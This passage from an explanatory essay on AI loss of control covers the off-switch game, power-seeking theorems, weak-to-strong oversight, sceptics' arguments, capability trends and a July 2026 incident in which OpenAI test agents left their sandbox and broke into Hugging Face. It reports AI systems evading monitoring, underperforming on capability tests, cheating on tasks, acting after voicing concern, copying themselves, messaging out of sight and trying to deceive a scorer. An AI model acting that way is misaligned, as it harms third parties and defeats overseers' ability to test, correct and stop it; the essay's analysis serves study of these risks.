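*s* measures how much more readily the person allows an action as its value rises, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the robot's expected gain from the person choosing based on the action's value rather than at random. The second is its expected loss if the switch were triggered at random, as in a lightning strike. The advantage is large when the robot is uncertain about the action's value and the person judges that value well.

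Developers cannot solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything alone, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value of its work, especially when it had more actions to choose from. They inferred that oversight is likely to be harder to preserve for systems that make more complex decisions, which supports claim 3 of the general argument.

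The model covers a single decision in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model by letting the person communicate preferences beforehand. It proves that when the person in this model is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. That uncertainty may not be enough on its own.

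The bigger limitation is that the robot in the game already aims at the person's good. Developers don't know how to guarantee that in a trained model, as the evidence on reward hacking shows. The game describes a design that would accept correction, but nobody has yet shown how to train a leading model to match it.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The instrumental-goal argument rests on the idea that staying switched on helps with most aims. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of this for agents that move between a finite number of states, receive a reward in each, and follow the best possible policy.

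Suppose, for example, that an agent can settle permanently in one of four states: switched off, or in room A, B or C. It cares only about its long-run average reward. If we assign any four different rewards to these states in every possible order, the off state gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the orderings. In the other three quarters, the best policy is to stay on.

Their theorems extend this reasoning to much more complicated environments. If one choice leads to everything another does, apart from the labels on the states, plus more, then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour the choice with more options as favour the other. "Most" in their results refers to a count of these shuffles. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leads to thousands of possible futures. Most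 reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the average value an agent could achieve from a given state across a range of reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

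This is a much milder idea of power than in stories about machines taking over. An agent that can choose between two rooms has more power than one that cannot, and nobody is worse off. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they did not prove it. They said they did not yet understand when power-seeking disempowers others. They also acknowledged that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so the choice is not random.

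Real systems rarely follow the best possible policy. Turner's later work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results to a broad class of decision-makers that need not be optimal, as long as changing a setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. The extended results apply to trained systems only insofar as those systems optimise the reward used in training. Turner has since argued that trained systems generally do not do this, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the caution when it reviews the theorems. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the right.

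### Do the theorems apply to trained systems?

Thorstad objects that a count of shuffles is not a probability. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would make most of the shuffles favour a crime. That does not mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his upbringing did not assign values at random, and training does not either. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that the theorems prove at most that designers need to use some judgement.

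He also proposes testing the theorems by replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, and so that developers could make agents safe by telling them about it. Anyone who thinks a sophisticated agent would see through this trick must accept that it can treat thousands of states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

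Gallow tests the claim under conditions that should favour it. He supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample of all possible desires and asks what it would probably choose. He proves that, for any two options in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more options, slight biases appear. In one of his examples, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, rather than one third each.

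Gallow finds that, across all the decisions he considers, there is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, keep one's present desires, and allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology. If a new kind of agent would disrupt the world, keeping it alive may even leave more to chance than shutting it down. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

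Gallow and Turner reach different results partly because they describe outcomes differently. Turner's agents care only about which states they visit, and being off is one of those states. Gallow's agent can also care about the choice itself. An agent calculating digits of π, for example, might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize more computers. Neither description clearly fits a language model, whose dispositions come from training and are far from random.

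The critics have the stronger case, because the theorems do not show that a trained system will seek power, let alone enough to disempower humanity. But trained systems may still be unsafe. Developers reward agents for finishing long tasks, which involves getting past obstacles, and an agent might learn to treat a shutdown as another obstacle. Only experiments can settle whether it does. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for self-preservation in models up to mid-2025 as "weakly plausible", based on a few narrow experiments. They added that such tests cannot refute the theoretical argument, because the behaviour might appear only in more capable systems.

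Thorstad also expects capable systems to understand morality too well to go badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that language models take instructions less literally than the imagined machines in older arguments. It is weaker evidence about what a model will do when it has tools and a score to maximise, since GPT-5.6 Sol stated a concern about a prohibited action and then performed it.

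### Can a weaker judge check a stronger worker?

An off switch is useful only if somebody knows when to press it. In the off-switch game, *e* is the person's error rate, and it is likely to rise as a system takes on work that people find hard to judge. Training has the same problem, because a person who cannot recognise bad work will reward some of it.

Checking is often much easier than doing. Anyone can verify a finished sudoku, and a computer can verify a mathematical proof that no person could have found. Other work is harder to check. A reviewer looking for a flaw hidden in a thousand pages of new code may need as much skill as the person who hid it. A plan for a company or an army may take years to succeed or fail, and by then it is too late to use the result as feedback.

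Burns and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to study this before any superhuman system existed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they let a small model play the part of the human judge. They trained it on correct answers, had it answer new questions, and then trained a much larger model on those answers, mistakes included. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct answers:

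share of the gap recovered = (student's score − judge's score) / (best possible score − judge's score)

Suppose the judge scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the same student scores 80% when trained on correct answers. The student has then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%. A student that only copied its judge would recover none of it.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its judge was a model at the level of GPT-2. This rose to nearly 80% when training favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the judge's. GPT-4 had apparently learned much of what it needed in pre-training, and the judge's flawed answers were enough to bring this out. But with the basic method, it recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task tested that most resembles how developers train real assistants.

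The experiment may also overstate how well the method works. The pre-training text already included human writing about many of these tasks, but it might not include any about work that no person can do. A strong model might also learn to imitate its human judges' mistakes, which would be easier for it to predict than a small model's mistakes.

In later experiments, the stronger model had a reason to defeat its overseer. For *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues at MIT had models of different strengths compete in four oversight games and rated them with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above its opponent should score about 91% in a game that favors neither side. The team then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap, allowing for a chain of intermediate overseers, each checking a slightly stronger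 model.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a flaw planted in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

These are simplified games, and the estimates come from a model fitted to the results. Even so, a developer would not want to rely on an overseer that misses nine out of ten planted flaws. The large difference between debate and the other games suggests that the success of oversight depends heavily on how developers set up the contest, and they can choose a setup that favours the judge.

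AI may also help improve methods of supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test that used small models as judge and student. Human researchers spent seven days on known methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, then raised this to 97% in five more days. But their best method brought no statistically significant improvement on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignore the judge. The people running the project caught the cheating in this case, but they still had to supervise the AI that was doing the research.

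### Speed and complexity

In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that no improvement in supervision would be enough to control a superintelligence. He divides meaningful control into five abilities: to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people would lose a contest over these abilities because the system would be faster and better at strategy. In his view, even a cooperative system would think too quickly, and about matters too complex, for people to direct it in any real sense.

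Suppose a system works 50 times as fast as a person, and an overseer spends an eight-hour day reviewing its plan. If the system does not wait, it will have done the equivalent of ten 40-hour weeks of human work by the time the review is over. A company that makes it wait loses most of the benefit of its speed.

Chin and colleagues make a similar point using an idea from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A controller needs "requisite variety", meaning enough different responses to deal with whatever might push events off course. It also needs to respond in time. A person with only an off switch has one response, which is too crude for a system that is doing many useful things and one harmful one.

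People already control many things that are much faster than they are. Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers to halt trading in a crash, and automated systems regulate nuclear reactors while people set the targets. An overseer can similarly use fast, narrow programs to watch a fast AI system. This works well where somebody can specify in advance what to watch for, such as a price that falls too far. Complexity is a more serious obstacle than speed, because it is harder to watch for a clever plan that nobody has thought of, and a monitor able to understand such a plan might itself need supervision.

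### Does mathematics rule out control?

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to prove that complete control is impossible. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), they considered a checking program that could tell, for any program and any input, whether running it would harm people. They showed that such a checker cannot exist:

1. Suppose that the checker does exist.
2. Take any program and build a new one around it. The new program runs the original in a harmless simulation and then, if the original ever finishes, harms people.
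3. The new program does harm exactly when the original finishes.
4. So the checker could determine whether any program will ever finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. People can still check particular programs, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, which will certainly finish. A cautious checker could approve only designs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some harmless ones. Engineers have used this approach for real software. In 2009 Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C, behaves as its specification requires.

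The argument also applies to ordinary software, so it cannot explain why a more capable system would be harder to control than a simple one. Practical obstacles matter more. A leading model has billions of weights, and proving a safety property of it would require a precise statement of what it must never do, but nobody can write a mathematical definition of harm to people. For now, developers can prove things about the software around a model, such as which files the model can open, but not about what it will try to do with them.

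### Is capability the same as power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A system might be able to plan a takeover of a power grid, but it cannot carry out the plan without access to the grid, and people decide whether it gets that access.

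In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, loss of control requires both that capability turn into power and that the power escape human direction. Those who fear superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first and hope that alignment will prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can make a model safe in every context, so they want to prevent the first by limiting what the model can reach and do.

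Narayanan and Kapoor draw their methods of control largely from existing engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets access only to what its task requires. Developers can also make actions reversible, have systems fall back to a safe state when something goes wrong, and use simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones. A person need not approve every decision, which would lose the benefits of automation and soon lead the person to approve decisions without checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

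They also deny that AI would outmatch the people trying to control it, because those people would have AI systems of their own. They concede that a person adds almost nothing to a chess program, but they think few real tasks are like chess. In many fields, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, which gives others a way to test the theory.

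Their answer to the paperclip machine is that nobody would put it in charge of anything. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and which stole them from the shop, would be back in the workshop the same day. Organisations give a system more important work only after it has done well at less important work. Competition need not change this. In the market for self-driving cars, Waymo had a cautious reputation and came out ahead, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and announced its closure. (Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, which would give people more time.)

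This is the best argument for expecting people to stay in control, because it does not depend on solving alignment. It also explains why a high test score is not alarming in itself. But each part of the argument depends on a condition that may not hold.

A system can sometimes obtain power that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke out of their test environment. Least privilege (giving a system only the access it needs) works only if the barriers are secure. A system that is better at finding software flaws is better at getting past those barriers, so its capability directly gives it more power. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will use AI to find the same flaws first and can prepare their defences in advance. Which side benefits more will vary by system.

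Requiring systems to earn trust on easier tasks works only if their behaviour on those tasks predicts their behaviour elsewhere. The paperclip robot fails its trial because its fault is obvious, but a system that behaves well only when it can tell it is on trial would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can address with better tests and by examining a model's internal workings. They may be right, but those methods are still incomplete, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often on one task when it was told in a single line that the task was part of a benchmark.

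People with AI assistants may be able to oversee a capable AI system, but only if the assistants are trustworthy. Assistants that are copies of the system will have the same faults. If the assistants are weaker than the system, a weak judge is still overseeing a strong worker, though the judge is better than an unaided person.

People may also choose to give AI systems too much control. An agent that can read all of a company's email and spend its money is more useful than one that has to ask permission. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the wish to let AI complete larger tasks end to end as "an ever-present temptation". They expect the resulting accidents to discourage this, as happened with self-driving cars, whose crashes are easy to see and to trace to a company. They admit that this did not work for social media, where people still argue about what harm the companies' algorithms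 have done.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales follows other writers on AI takeover in using "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of aims, such as money. People can lose control without an AI system having power in this sense, as when fake evidence overwhelms a court. A company could also give an AI system no money and still come to depend on its advice so heavily that nobody there could run the business without it.

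Such dependence changes the off-switch game, which assumes that switching the system off does no harm. Suppose a hospital relies on a system so heavily that switching it off would do 15 units of harm, and the system is about to do something that will cause 10. A perfectly rational person who understands the situation will leave it running, even though the switch still works and the system has not resisted. A backup that can take over would reduce the harm from switching off, provided that the hospital maintains it and the staff still know how to use it.

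## Are existing systems too limited for the argument to apply?

In 2023 several prominent researchers objected that no existing AI system came close to being able to resist being switched off or deceive the people who check its work. Some thought that no language model ever would. If they were right, the five claims might describe a real problem, but only for machines that nobody yet knew how to build.

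### What the sceptics said in 2023

Two of them took part in a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, on the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports that a clear majority of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, but the side opposing it had gained 4% of the vote by the end.

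LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, expected AI to reach human level eventually, but not through language models. In an interview that The Hub recorded before the debate, he said that current systems could not plan and that it was hard to get even the best of them to run for an hour without crashing. He thought they lacked essential components, including a world model, which his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes as an internal simulation that predicts what each possible action would lead to. A system with a world model can compare several courses of action before taking any of them, while a language model, on his account, just produces the next likely word.

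He also argued mathematically that errors build up over the words of an answer as they do over the steps of a task. In lecture slides from March 2023, LeCun supposed that each token (a word or part of a word) a language model writes has a small chance of making the whole answer wrong. If that chance is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than a 0.005% chance. LeCun thought nobody could fix this without a major redesign, so such a system would always fail at long pieces of work.

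Mitchell told The Hub that people learn how the world works by acting on it from infancy, and that much of this knowledge is never written down. She doubted that language models could have it, because they learn only from text. She said that they had no desires or agency of their own. Her example was a widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and had lied to him. Mitchell found that GPT-4 could not use the web, and that a person had suggested the hiring website and typed in every step.

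The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had made the point about text more sharply in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined a very clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually takes one person's place without the other noticing. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to send. In the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors likewise described language models as stitching together sequences of words without any reference to meaning.

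The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought existing systems were badly limited but still dangerous. He signed the pause letter, but in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023) he doubted that language models had much to do with superintelligence. His worry for the near future was that companies would widely deploy mediocre AI even though it was too unreliable to trust.

### Three claims in one objection

"AI is too limited" can mean at least three things, and people often move from one to another without saying so.

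| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| No existing system could cause a loss of control | A system that has the necessary abilities, or an actual case |
| Language models will never be able to cause one | Steady progress on tasks that supposedly need the component they lack |
| The danger is too distant to act on now | Signs that it could arrive before precautions are ready |

None of the sceptics claimed that existing systems are harmless. Mitchell expected AI to magnify disinformation and bias, and Gebru and Bender wrote mostly about harms that were already happening. The sceptics also held different versions of the second claim. LeCun thought that language models were a dead end but that other designs, including his own, could reach human level. Mitchell said she could not possibly tell what AI would be like in 500 years.

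LeCun's version is also reassuring only if scaling up language models does not lead to human-level intelligence. He told The Hub that these models are "intrinsically unsafe" and would remain so if it did, but he was relaxed because he did not believe it would. His position therefore becomes less reassuring as the models become more capable.

### How capabilities have changed since 2023

Three measures give an idea of the change, but only one, the length of task that AI agents can finish, has a figure for 2023. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each takes a skilled person. They then tested a series of models and used each model's success rates to estimate the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, released in March 2023,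 that length was about five minutes.

By April 2026, agents were finishing three-hour tasks 80% of the time, according to Benjamin Todd's record of forecasts. That is 36 times as long as the earlier figure, at a stricter standard of success. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had put the length of task that agents could reliably complete at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, so part of their evidence was out of date within weeks. If the length has merely kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about six hours by November. The hours measure how long the tasks take people, and are a poor guide to how long an agent can run. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since each has a clear goal and usually an automatic score.

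The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests messier work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken more than 11 hours. The researchers gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

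FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems at the level of their own research, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of the problems when the tier appeared in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch said the tier could no longer distinguish between the best models.

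Results in mathematics and programming may overstate AI's general ability, because a computer can mark the answers and developers can therefore train on them easily. The freelance projects are better evidence of general ability, since a computer can't mark work such as an architect's drawing. The best agent still fails on most of these projects, but the top success rate rose from almost zero to two in five within 13 months.

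### Which predictions failed, and which limits remain

In a January 2022 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no text contains the fact that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. A little over a year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions. LeCun had underestimated how much one can work out about the physical world from a very large amount of writing.

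LeCun's argument about accumulating errors has also held up poorly. It implies that almost none of the long chains of reasoning models now write before answering should end correctly, yet many do. He treated every error as permanent, but a model that writes out its reasoning can notice a mistake and correct it. Errors still accumulate when an agent fails to notice them, so an agent that finishes 80% of three-hour tasks would probably fail at a project made up of many such tasks.

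Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 their question about fending off a bear with sticks, and its replies were no help. A current chatbot gives sensible advice. They could reply that the chatbot has read thousands of pages about bears and sticks, which their octopus had not, and that it still does not understand what it writes. They may be right, but their argument was about meaning, and loss of control depends on what a system can do. A program that finds and exploits a security hole is dangerous whether or not it understands anything.

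Mitchell was right about the CAPTCHA story and usefully corrected careless reporting, but the correction is now outdated. An agent in 2026 can browse the web, write to people and spend money without anyone typing in the steps.

The sceptics were right about some things. Marcus and LeCun both doubted that making language models bigger would be enough, and Bengio and colleagues say that improvements increasingly come from post-training, although larger pre-training runs also continued to help. But if developers can add what is missing to a language model, it hardly matters for control that scaling alone was not enough.

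Existing systems' abilities are also uneven. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems could answer expert science questions but had trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors during long tasks. This unevenness is an obstacle to any plan with many different steps, because weakness in one required ability can ruin the whole plan. It is less reassuring about harm that requires only one strong ability, such as breaking into computers.

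The hardest limit to overcome may be physical. Leading models run on specialised chips in data centres, where people supply the power, replace the parts and pay the bills. No AI system could keep this running without human help, but the people it depends on need not be its developer. In their July 2026 agenda from Singapore, Bengio and colleagues mention agents that have earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. An agent that can pay for computing power depends on whoever will sell it, and the seller may not know who the customer is.

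### What a system would need in order to escape control

None of the three measures directly tests for loss of control. A system could excel at architecture and mathematics and have no way to evade its operators. In their February report, Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities relevant to loss of control, but note that experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level. The table puts two of the seven, theory of mind and persuasion, in one row.

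| Ability | What it would allow | Evidence by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as an agent | Carrying out long plans in spite of obstacles | Agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress |
| Deception | Giving people false beliefs about the system's aims and actions | In laboratory tests, models made false statements about what they had done |
| Theory of mind and persuasion | Predicting what people think, and changing it | In experiments, AI-written text could be as effective as human writing |
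| Situational awareness | Using information about itself, such as whether it is in a test | Leading models were starting to show this reliably |
| Evading oversight | Getting around monitoring or switching it off | Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring |
| Replication | Making copies of itself elsewhere and adapting them | One model copied what researchers had told it were its own weights, but models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting computers |

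In one example, a game-playing AI explained its silence to another player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. In another, some models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. The second example is more troubling because it affects the evidence about what models can do.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. Most of the examples came from artificial settings, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. A real escape would also require a system to combine several abilities in sequence over a long period, which no system could do at the time.

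Escaping requires a combination of abilities. This is a good reason to doubt that existing systems could escape, but a weaker reason to expect much warning before one can. Suppose for simplicity that an escape needs all seven abilities, and that each works half the time, independently of the others. All seven then work together in less than 1% of attempts. If each works 90% of the time, the figure is 48%. Someone who watched only for complete escapes would see almost none for a long time, even while every ability was steadily improving.

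That conclusion is ten months old, and some of the tests behind it were older. The replication results include tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models had already replaced. Since February, developers have released Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, among others. Bengio and colleagues noted in July that Mythos Preview had shown significantly greater ability in cyberattacks. They still described current systems as not capable enough for loss of control, but they cited the February report for this, so their statement is not independent evidence.

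It does report that behaviour that undermines oversight had become a major obstacle to safety testing. Apollo Research tested a Claude 4.6 model before release and found that the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment. More generally, a model could behave worse than it does in any test, and testers who find no dangerous ability may have missed one.

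Existing systems probably still could not cause a loss of control in the severe sense. Nobody has demonstrated one that combines the abilities in the table and keeps them while people are trying to stop it. But the support for this conclusion is weaker than it was in February, and in July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that was meant to contain them.

### What LeCun and Marcus say in 2026

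LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, so he now has a commercial interest in his view of language models, as his opponents do in theirs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported in July that he still considers language models a dead end. At an event in Seoul in October, he said that they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

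The same day, he told reporters that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him in Korean as saying that AI merely replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large, because software runs banks, hospitals and power grids, and also enforces the limits on AI agents. His claim about other fields is hard to test, because most human professionals also spend their days applying knowledge that others worked out. An agent that did the same, quickly and in thousands of copies, could still be difficult to control.

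LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the July break-in and called such incidents "totally preventable" in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In his view, the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, and the fault lay with "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test them. He may be right about the sandboxes, but this is no longer the objection he made in 2023, because an agent that cannot plan doesn't need a well-built sandbox. His position now depends on developers building good barriers and watching over them, and we can't tell from the limits of language models whether they will.

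Marcus has moved in nearly the opposite direction while remaining sceptical. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he denies that machines are trying to take over the world or will be soon. He says superintelligence does not exist yet but presumably will. His main complaint is that people who predict extinction never explain convincingly how it would happen, and seem to him to know nothing about how wars work. A day earlier, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he had accused the leading companies of doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without the public's consent or a serious plan to limit the risks.

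The two essays are consistent. Marcus doubts the most extreme outcome because he thinks people are too numerous, too varied and too spread out to die out easily. This argument rests on human resilience, so it would apply to a much more capable system too. It doesn't rule out disasters well short of extinction, including some that people could undo only with terrible losses, and those would count as loss of control.

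### Is it too early to act?

LeCun gave the best argument for waiting when he spoke to The Hub. He said nobody has yet invented the design that will reach human-level intelligence, so asking engineers to make it safe is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. Engineers then could not have tested turbine blades that did not exist, and any safety rules they wrote might not have suited the turbojets that were later built.

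The comparison works only if language models are the wrong design. If the dangerous system turns out to be a descendant of today's models, engineers can already study an early version of it. Some preparation would also be useful for either a language model or a world model, including secure test environments, independent testers and a duty to report accidents.

Bengio told The Hub that he did not know when dangerous systems would arrive, but would worry even if they took 20 years, because the world had spent decades doing little about climate change. Whether it is safe to wait depends on how long the danger will take to arrive compared with how long the precautions will take. Suppose it takes ten years to develop good methods of control and agree on rules. Someone who thinks dangerous systems are probably 30 years away, but gives them a 10% chance of arriving within ten, has a 10% chance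 of being caught unprepared if work starts today and a greater one if it starts later. To justify waiting, one must be nearly certain that the danger is distant.

Recent experience gives little reason for that kind of certainty. AI solved a major open problem in mathematics almost three decades before the median AI researcher had expected. Forecasters could be wrong in the other direction next time, and an AI that is good at mathematics is not necessarily hard to control. Still, of the three claims, the claim that advanced AI is far off has weakened the most since 2023. How much that claim matters also depends on the action proposed. Funding better tests is cheap, but halting all development for years would need a much stronger case.

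### Can anything refute an argument about the future?

People who fear loss of control usually reply that their argument is about future systems. Bengio said in 2023 that he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. He agreed with LeCun that something was missing, which he called "System 2", a psychology term for slow, deliberate thinking. He worried about what would happen once researchers found it, which he thought might take a few years or decades. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step before answering, which looks like at least part of what he meant.

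The reply is logically sound, because the harmlessness of a weak system is little evidence of how a much more capable one would behave. Sceptics answer that it makes the argument very hard to refute and lets its proponents go on predicting disaster indefinitely. If a system misbehaves, they can call that an early sign of the danger, and if it behaves well, they can say it was not capable enough to count.

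Sceptics can fairly complain that the bare claim that a dangerous system might come one day is untestable. The complaint is less fair to the longer argument, which has consequences that people can check before any disaster. If greater capability makes systems harder to control, more capable models should be better at recognising tests and finding loopholes, and this has happened. They should also be harder to train into good behaviour, but the evidence for this is mixed. The newest models from several developers cheat less often than their predecessors, at least when they may know they are being tested. A long run of increasingly capable models that behaved just as well when they had no way to recognise a test would be strong evidence against the argument.

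The claim that language models are a dead end can become just as hard to test. In 2022 models were said not to know that objects on a table move with it. In 2026 they are said to lack a *reliable* grasp of physical laws, and "reliable" can always mean a little better than the latest model. LeCun did at least set a deadline. In June 2023 he bet that language models of the present kind would disappear by June 2028, replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and plan.

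## Has a developer already lost control of a system?

The July 2026 break-in that LeCun dismissed is the most serious incident of its kind that any AI developer has disclosed. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of the agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People stopped them and the damage was limited, but there is still no agreement about how much the incident matters for more capable systems.

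### What happened in July 2026

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran its models without the safeguards that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks. It did so to measure the most the models could do, it explained when it disclosed the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model the company never planned to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

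The first signs had come in May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues' reconstruction of events in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026).

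| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but nobody stops the runs |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after partial repairs |
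| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents to the break-in |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models and finds a last copy still running on the 29th |

The agents were apparently trying to do better on the test. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board during the break-in, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Stuck agents looked elsewhere for solutions and inferred that Hugging Face might have some. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task. But some had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent got its answer, so they spent days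 trying to deceive it. The version OpenAI was using made no such check, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

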